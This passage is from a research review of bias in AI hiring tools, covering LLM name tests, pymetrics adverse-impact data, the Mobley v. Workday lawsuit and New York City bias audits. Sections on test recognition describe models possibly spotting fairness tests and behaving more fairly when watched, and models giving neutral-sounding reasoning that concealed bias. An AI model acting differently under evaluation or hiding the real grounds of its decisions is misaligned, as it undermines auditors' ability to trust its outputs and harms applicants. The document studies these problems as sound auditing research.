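Asian applicants tended to get the highest salary estimates, and white and Native American applicants the lowest. Keita and colleagues also asked the models to identify each applicant's group. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the white versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly answering that the group was unclear. The models may therefore have responded to any clear sign of minority background, or to the affiliations themselves, some of which could look like relevant experience, rather than undervalued white applicants.

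In a follow-up experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the cues by combining men's names, titles and pronouns with the descriptive words from the women's versions, and the reverse. For the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of four models. The descriptive words from the men's versions raised it by 1.0 to 2.5 percent in all four. The researchers did not run an equivalent experiment for race, so we do not know how much of the racial difference came from names.

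The job suggestions included managerial work only slightly more often for men. The lists for the male and female versions of a résumé still differed considerably. GPT-4o mini's top five jobs for the two versions had an average overlap of 0.37, which is the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists. Two lists of five would score 0.43 (3 ÷ 7) if they shared three titles and 0.25 (2 ÷ 8) if they shared two. Some of this variation is random, because a model can also suggest different jobs when it sees the same résumé twice.

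The written recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when describing women. Most of that difference followed the descriptive words in the résumés, and the name, title and pronouns rarely had a detectable effect. A model can therefore show a gap in one decision but not in another, even for the same applicant.

In simpler tasks, the order in which names are presented can matter more than race. Bhetwal and colleagues asked small models which of two names better fitted a sentence. The odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, while moving a stereotypically white name from one position to the other changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.5. They also cite an earlier experiment by Huy Nghiem and others in which models favored white women in hiring across 40 occupations, and recommended salaries for equally qualified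 candidates differed by up to 5 percent between groups.

### How large are these gaps compared with human ones?

GPT-3.5's gap in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* matches, in percentage points, the gap Kline and colleagues found at large American companies. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's gap with a smaller human figure of 1.6 points, which they say accounts for differences between employers and occupations. The callback ratios are less similar because the model said yes to nearly everyone. The models' rates below are approximate because they are calculated from each model's rounded average and its gap.

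| Who decided | White names | Black names | Callback gap | Callback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| 108 large American companies | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.1% | 89.9% | 2.1 points | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.9% | 78.1% | −0.1 points | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.2% | 65.8% | −1.6 points | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.5% | −3.0 points | 1.07 |

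GPT-3.5 rejected about 10.1 percent of Black applicants and 7.9 percent of white ones. A Black name therefore raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter, even though the ratio of 0.98 looks almost fair. An employer with many applicants could not interview 91 percent of them and would need a stricter standard, which could make the ratio much lower.

The largest gap among the later models is small compared with the gaps at the worst human employers. Llama 3.1 8B gave Black names an advantage of about 7 percent. At the companies with the worst grade in the American report card, white names had an average advantage of more than 20 percent.

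These results are good evidence against the idea that language models generally reproduce the human penalty for Black names. A substantial penalty now seems unlikely when an employer asks a recent model a simple question about an applicant. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because several of the fourteen were smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' products, and the newest dates from April 2026. An employer's own instructions could also change how a model treats names.

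A small preference for Black names would be disparate treatment even if it offset some human discrimination, because the decision would depend on an applicant's perceived race. It would also benefit whoever applied to a firm that used such a model, and they may not be the people other employers had turned away.

The results are also mostly about American names and jobs. A French employer cannot tell from them whether a model will penalise North African names, which face one of the largest penalties from human employers in the nine-country comparison. To find out, the employer would need to test the model on French applications, with names that French readers recognise as North African.

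## How far can a name test of a language model be trusted?

A name test can show that one language model, asked one kind of question, treats two groups of names alike to within a stated margin. It is much weaker evidence about the same model in other uses. The format of the question, the order of the applicants, how an application reveals ethnicity and the details of the job can change the size of the gap between the groups, and sometimes its direction.

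### Rating, ranking and listing order

Researchers disagree partly because they ask models for different kinds of answer. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, under names typical of four ethnic groups. When the models rated each request alone from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones and Asian applicants 0.05 points higher. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, Asian applicants ranked 0.067 positions below white ones, and Black applicants did about as well as white ones. These differences are tiny, but for Asian applicants the two formats lead to opposite conclusions.

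The format also matters in tests of sex discrimination. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for the same job, and showed each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When they scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. A coarse scale may hide a weak preference, because two similar CVs often get the same score.

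The order of the candidates can distort side-by-side comparisons. Most of Rozado's models favoured whichever candidate came first. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that three older models preferred the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. When GPT-4o mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in the favoured position up to 92.8 percent of the time.

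Showing every pair in both orders keeps an effect of order from being mistaken for an effect of the name. But when a model strongly favours one position, the name can change few of the results. If the favoured position wins 93 percent of comparisons and every exception goes to a woman, women still win only 57 percent overall.

### A large test that found almost nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve fictitious profiles in each field and put each one under the same 40 names from Elder and Hayes's validated list, with equal numbers of men's and women's names from four ethnic groups. The profiles were therefore identical across groups.

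Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) rated the profiles from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked them in sets of four, with ties allowed. Including additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. Because they ran so many tests, they used a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent, as Kline and colleagues did for their 108 firms. To count as significant, a single comparison needed a p-value below about 0.0014 (0.05 ÷ 36), and none of the 36 met that threshold.

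In the yes-or-no hiring test, the answers for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval excluded differences of more than half a point in either direction. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points among large employers, so these models did not reproduce that gap on these profiles.

But that interval is suspiciously narrow, because 600 independent answers per group would leave an uncertainty of more than five points either way. The models must have given each profile nearly the same answer under every name. With only twelve profiles, there may have been few borderline cases, which is where names mattered most in the test by An, Acquaye and colleagues.

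The ratings are stronger evidence of a difference. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, which is significant by the ordinary threshold but not by the stricter one. Four of the five models favored Black names in hiring, and Gaebler and colleagues had found an advantage in the same direction. These results fit a very small preference for Black names better than no preference. The preference may depend on the settings, because when two of the models could reason before answering, their advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

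The order of the applicants affected their rankings about as much as their names did. The first of four applicants gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The order effect looks larger, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

### From "nothing found" to "nothing larger than this"

A test can find nothing because it is too weak. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences of known size to the triage rankings and looked at whether their analysis recovered them. The sizes are in standard deviations:

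| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted differences. It estimated the smaller ones fairly well, but their intervals included zero, so it could have missed real gaps of that size. Planted differences check only the statistics, so they can't show whether the models detected the names.

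An equivalence test gives a more precise limit. An ordinary test checks whether a difference of zero is implausible, while an equivalence test checks whether any difference as large as a chosen margin is implausible. The researcher sets the margin and then calculates a 90 percent interval:

estimated difference ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the researcher can exclude a difference that large. (The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5 percent each.)

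Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published differences as their margins. For hiring ratings, the upper end of the interval is 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.085 points, just below the 0.090 margin. The models could therefore still favor Black names by nearly as much as Lukk found.

The hiring rankings were at first far too imprecise. Their standard error was 0.090 positions, which was larger than the margin of 0.067. The researchers disclose that they added 600 more sets of four applicants after seeing this result. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black names, with a standard error of 0.027. The resulting interval, from −0.036 to +0.052, excludes a difference as large as the margin. Part of the improvement in precision came from a change of statistical model, which had already reduced the standard error on the original data to about 0.057.

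A limit of 0.052 positions is about 0.05 standard deviations. As a rough guide, if two groups' scores differed by that much and an employer selected the top 1 percent, the impact ratio would be about 0.88. So the hiring result excludes a serious ranking gap, at least on these profiles.

In the lending and triage rankings, this study could miss a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported. The smallest difference a test has the usual 80 percent chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, or two to three times the margin.

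It is also unclear why Lukk's reversal disappeared. Vohra and Ravikiran ran their five models on Lukk's original requests and got differences in the same directions, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The charity requests or the instruction that allowed ties may be responsible.

### Asking the same question twice

A model may change its answer even when the prompt and the CV stay the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two recent models score each of 572 unchanged CVs seven times. On a scale of 0 to 100, a CV's score typically varied by 4.1 points with GPT-6 Luna and 1.4 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. In an average run, Luna's five-person shortlists were missing 30 percent of the CVs that belonged on them, and Sol's were missing 18 percent.

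When the researchers added a name from one of four ethnic groups, 6 to 10 percent of the CVs on Sol's original shortlists dropped off. Simply running the model again changed the shortlists more than this. A researcher who ran each version once could easily mistake this variation between runs for an effect of names. The same problem affects the pairs in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* in which a model accepted only one of two equivalent applicants.

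Instability can also hide a real effect. JEV, a system that returns a score without writing any text, varied by only 0.5 points between runs. It scored Black names 0.24 points higher than white ones, a statistically significant difference. If run-to-run variation were the only source of noise, detecting that difference would take about 70 pairs of CVs with JEV but about 4,600 with Luna. The GPT models are not necessarily fairer than JEV, even though neither showed a significant ethnic difference in scores.

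### A name is only one sign of ethnicity

In their advice experiment, Tonneau and colleagues signalled race in four ways: a first name, the user's dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. Their 14.8 million prompts covered three models and three subjects. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two of the signals produced clear racial differences in opposite directions.

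The researchers then used the direction that most signals gave as the reference. A test using only one signal would have given the opposite result in about a third of cases. Names rarely differed from the majority, while dialect and earlier conversations often did. The majority isn't necessarily right, but these results show that a finding about names may not apply when something else reveals an applicant's ethnicity.

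The choice of name list mattered much less. Three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between dialect and the other signals was about 0.49.

Names may also be a weak signal to a machine. When asked to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 identified only 9 to 36 percent of users with Black first names as Black, depending on the list of names. Llama 3.1 identified 5 to 11 percent. Both models identified more than 99 percent of users with an explicit label. In Gaddis's survey, people recognised Black first names 75 percent of the time.

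If a model responds only to the race it infers, poor recognition of names shrinks the measured gap, as it does with employers. However, a model's guess when asked about race does not reliably show what affects its other answers. OLMo 2, the third model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models recognised the names, so weak recognition may explain part of their result.

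### Short prompts and realistic ones

Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained an application and a brief instruction but no information about the employer, which could matter. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always with an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. Adding the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

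The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the decisions and so did not reveal the bias. An employer therefore cannot rely on a model's explanations instead of a name test. Newer models may respond differently to realistic details, but a test with short prompts cannot show whether they do.

### When a model recognises the test

Many name tests are easy to recognise because they show a model several copies of one application under different names. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each was for. The models identified the obvious tests as fairness tests every time when given multiple-choice answers, and 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words.

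In those obvious tests, the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. They also did this whenever the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks are a sensible answer to identical qualifications, so the ties don't show that the models recognised the test and hid a preference.

The researchers also disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often. On the multiple-choice question, models labelled 70 percent of these sets as fairness tests. However, they gave the same answer for 74 percent of similar sets with no ethnic difference, so listing that option probably prompted the answer. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2 percent of the disguised sets fairness tests.

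Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test does not reveal whether it did so while answering the original question, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

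There is better evidence that wording typical of bias tests changes a model's answers, whatever the reason. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six models choose pronouns for people described by a physical trait. Mentioning gender or phrasing the prompt as a task made the models use "they" more and "he" less. When the researchers slightly changed prompts from earlier studies, the measured gender bias often shifted or reversed.

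The models Lukk tested also behaved differently when the comparison was less obvious. Nearly all of them split $10,000 equally among requests that differed only in the applicants' names. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits became rare, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests the models may have detected the test, learned from similar published tests, or given the correct answer to identical requests.

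When a model can easily recognize a name test and the test shows no gap, we can't tell whether the model treats everyone equally or does so only when the comparison is obvious. The result may still be right, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model recognized the test.

### Machine tests compared with field experiments

A name test is far cheaper and more controlled than a correspondence experiment. Kline and colleagues needed about two years to send 83,643 applications. Ul Haq and colleagues paid $23 for all their requests to GPT-6 Luna and $291 for those to GPT-6.1 Sol. Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly to measure how much its answers vary by chance, which they can't do with an employer.

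A large number of requests can make a test seem broader than it is. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results come from twelve profiles, while Kline and colleagues applied for 11,114 real jobs. Asking a model about the same twelve profiles another thousand times would make the results more precise but wouldn't show how it treats other applicants.

A correspondence experiment also measures how employers treat applicants for their own vacancies, under their own procedures and alongside real competitors. In a name test of a model, the researcher writes the prompt and usually chooses the applicants and the cut-off. The lack of a real job affects a model's incentives less than it would a person's, because a bad hire has no consequences for the model in either case. The greater problem is that the test leaves out the employer's instructions and the recruiter who may overrule the score.

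A field experiment estimates average behaviour across many employers well but usually reveals little about any one of them, whereas a name test can measure one system very precisely but doesn't show how employers will use that system.

### What a sound name test needs

A test should include the format the employer will use. If the system may rate, accept or rank applicants at different stages, the test should cover each of these formats. When the model ranks applicants, the test should rotate the order in which they are listed. Researchers should also check whether the result depends on how they analyse the data. Keita and colleagues estimated the gender gap they found in salaries in 48 ways, and the gap persisted.

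A name test should use many names for each group, all taken from a validated list. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest a white American man. With only one or two names per group, a quirk like this could look like a racial difference. Testers should also check separately whether the model associates the names with the intended groups.

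The applications in a name test must be equally good for every group. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule when they reworded their instructions. In the part of the study that used one version, Black names appeared more often on weaker applications and seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. After correction for this imbalance, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

Planted differences show what the analysis can detect, and harmless changes to an application show how much the system reacts to any change. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* reports that software for retrieving résumés can be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. The test should also include clearly suitable and unsuitable applicants because, as Webster warned, a system that cannot tell them apart may look fair. Ul Haq and colleagues found that Laya, which also scores without writing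 text, gave identical results in every run but was barely better than chance at picking out suitable CVs.

The test should use realistic applications and the system as the employer uses it, with the same job descriptions, instructions, settings and cut-off. Real applications also reveal ethnicity through details such as clubs, languages and colleges, so some versions should vary those as well as the name. The employer should decide the largest gap between groups it will accept before seeing the results, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

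## What is known about screening systems in real use, and what does the law ask of them?

Outside researchers can rarely test a screening system as employers use it, because vendors keep the software and its results private. One exception is pymetrics, which scored job applicants by how they played online games. It gave researchers records of about 4.2 million real applications, under an agreement that it could not edit or veto their work. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that the software, which did not use applicants' names, recommended Black applicants at a much lower rate than another group for about one in ten of the positions they could check.

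### Screening by game

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a lower one meant "do not recommend".

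The models recommended 58 percent of a position's applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 42 percent as rejected, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to review by hand. The assumption is reasonable, but they had no data on what employers did with the recommendations. They cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time.

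A name test of this software would show no gap, because the models scored only the games. Any difference between ethnic groups had to come from how their members played. The company also tried to remove group differences from each model before a client used it. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that it had done so for all seven.

### An average that looks acceptable

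About 40 percent of applicants stated their race. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all of these applications, every group's impact ratio was well above 0.8, the US threshold known as the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same thing. The results for individual positions were different:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions checked | Positions with adverse impact |
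|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and chance was an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked the second condition with a standard test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

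Here p₁ is the share of applicants the model recommended in the group it recommended at the highest rate, p₂ is the share it recommended in the group being compared, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the share recommended in the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because they tested hundreds of positions, the researchers then applied a correction that limits false discoveries to 5 percent of findings on average, the same limit that Kline and colleagues used for companies. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 percent of positions.

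The 10.6 percent amounts to 82 positions, and they attracted many people. They received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26 percent as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.)

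If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced, or 29 more for every 100 they sent to these positions. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or 25 per 100. These gaps are much larger than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found for names, but they measure something different, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

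### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can hide adverse impact because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a system that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
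| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.92 |

The combined ratio looks fine, but it doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Pooling recommendation rates across jobs can mislead even when the same group has the lower rate in every job, if the groups apply for those jobs in different proportions. Suppose a system recommends 80 percent of white and 70 percent of Black applicants for a warehouse job, and 40 percent of white and 28 percent of Black applicants for a finance job. If 80 percent of Black applicants but only half of white applicants apply for the warehouse job, and the rest apply for the finance job, the pooled rate is slightly higher for Black applicants (61.6 percent) than for white applicants (60 percent), even though Black applicants have the lower rate for both jobs.

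Few positions in the pymetrics data strongly favoured Black applicants, and only four had adverse impact on white applicants. The more common problem was probably dilution, in which large gaps in a minority of positions were averaged with small gaps in many others. Even grouping similar jobs could hide adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, yet one in six of those positions had adverse impact on them.

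US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues are right to check positions separately. The rule was written for one employer at a time, and averaging results across a vendor's 156 employers can hide disparities in individual jobs.

### Is the count too high or too low?

The researchers expect that their count is too low, because most applicants did not state their race and a position was checked for a group only if at least 30 people from that group applied. Positions with few applicants can also fail the significance test. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67, as in the finance example, but z is only 1.93, so the position would not be counted.

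Other features of the method could raise the count. Each group is compared with the most recommended group, which may rank first partly by luck when a position has few applicants. People who state their race may also differ from those who don't.

More fundamentally, adverse impact does not show that a model is wrong about anybody. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, or of whether the games predict good work, so they could not say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Their 10.6 percent is also not comparable with the finding by Kline and colleagues that employers discriminated in at least 7 percent of jobs. The 7 percent is a minimum that covers any unequal treatment of equivalent applications, however small, while the pymetrics figure counts only large differences in outcomes between real applicants.

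It is unclear why the differences appeared in models that pymetrics had tried to correct. Applicants for a position may have differed from the people whose results the company had used to check the model. If so, checking a model before launch can't replace monitoring it afterwards. The finding may not apply to software that reads résumés, which uses different information about applicants and can go wrong in different ways.

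### Rejected by every employer

The pymetrics data also cover people who applied to several employers that use the same vendor. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten.

To find out how many such cases chance would produce, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline for employers that decide independently. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the probability of rejection by all k positions is

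(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent and the decisions were independent, 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02 percent of those who applied to ten. The paper's baseline uses the actual rate at each position, since some positions rejected more than the average. The observed share of applicants rejected everywhere was still higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

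Part of the reason is that the company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect any application in that period. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and an applicant scored by the same model at two companies would get exactly the same score. But few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers, so most of the effect must come from different models that reward similar results.

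To see whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

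To compare this with human recruiters, Bommasani and colleagues ran the same calculation on data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, treating résumés with the same first name and other key traits as one applicant. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently (p = 0.69). They conclude that correlated rejection may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

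That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so there were few weak candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants vary. One with little relevant experience may hear nothing from ten unconnected recruiters, and those rejections would be correlated too. A fair comparison would have one vendor's software and separate recruiters judge the same real applicants. The vendor study establishes that rejections by one vendor's models are far from independent, but not how much of the correlation the shared vendor causes.

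### Did software cause the gaps in the large American experiment?

Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some of the 108 companies they tested discriminated more than others. Many of the companies may have used screening software, so a few vendors could have been responsible for the racial gaps, but the gaps varied little between the suppliers of the companies' hiring websites.

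This evidence is useful but indirect. Two companies can use the same hiring website and configure it differently. Workday, a large supplier of such software, says that each customer decides whether to switch on its screening features. Comparing suppliers also cannot reveal a bias that is the same in all their software. The experiment ended in 2021, before employers had access to today's language models.

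### Do reviewers follow a biased recommendation?

Vendors often point out that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if that person is willing to disagree with the software.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. They signalled race through names and membership of ethnic organisations. When participants had no recommendations, or recommendations without a racial preference, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 percent of cases. Some followed the recommendations even when they thought them poor. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made participants 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes.

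The researchers controlled the system's preferences, so its recommendations almost certainly changed people's choices. However, the participants were not filling their own vacancies. A recruiter might take more care when they will have to work with the new employee, or less when they have 2,400 applications to review.

Research from real companies is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's advice led to better or less conventional hires, but also one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. So human review is not a dependable safeguard, and an employer that relies on it should check how often reviewers overrule the software and for which applicants.

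### How US discrimination law applies to software

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes no exception for software, so applicants can bring claims of disparate treatment or adverse impact.

In a disparate treatment case against an employer whose system marks down Black names, the hard part is proving intent. According to Kline and colleagues, a court can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment, without a confession. But an employer may not know that its software responds to names. Results from a correspondence experiment could help to build such a case, but it is uncertain whether they would be enough to win it. The same is probably true of a name test.

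An applicant who brings an adverse impact claim does not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. If the applicant shows that a particular practice causes the gap between groups, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can then answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked. An impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anybody broke the law. A pymetrics client with a ratio of 0.67, for example, might have a good defence if the games predicted job performance well.

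### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on screening software concerns Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at firms that use its software and that all of them rejected him, one within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have served as a proxy for race. He also alleges that Workday's tools include assessments from pymetrics.

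Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The law covers "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it the job of rejecting applicants, whether it does that job with people or with software.

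Lin explained the reasoning with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his adverse impact claims to continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections, their timing, and his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the software discriminates.

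Evidence about race has to come from comparing many applicants, because one person's rejections do not show which detail of the applications caused them. A hundred rejections in a row are unlikely to be bad luck if each decision is independent. When one applicant in ten passes the first screening, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But the pymetrics data show that decisions by one vendor's software may not be independent.

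Several later rulings have favoured the applicants. In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let the company bring an early appeal on the age claims.

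Mobley's own race claim continues, although HR Dive reported that the June ruling also threw out a race-based adverse impact claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the dismissed claim belonged to another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, who is Asian American. Lin dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

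The plaintiffs suing Workday wanted the data from the company's own bias tests. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests its products rigorously, as Workday does, without having to show the results to applicants who sue.

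In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. They allege that Workday trains its systems on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, according to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies this and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers control the decisions.

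Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments from the filings. The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Workday says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

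If that last point is correct, it weakens any argument based on rejections alone, because applicants evidently also hear nothing from employers that don't use the features. It does not show that the features are fair, which would require comparing the groups' selection rates at employers with each feature on and off. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

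### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates hiring software directly. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

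For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor result as long as it publishes the result, though that use may still violate other laws.

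These audits usually compare real applicants rather than testing names, so each method can find a problem that the other misses. A tool that exactly copied the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment would have an impact ratio of about 0.92 and look unremarkable in a New York audit, even though it treated otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names. A pymetrics model with a ratio of 0.67 would stand out in an audit of its own position but pass every name test.

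The median rule is also a problem because few employers interview half of their applicants. In the earlier example of how a cutoff magnifies a small difference, the ratio was 0.92 at the median and 0.76 when only the top 1 percent passed. The audit would report a ratio close to 0.92, whatever cutoff the employer used.

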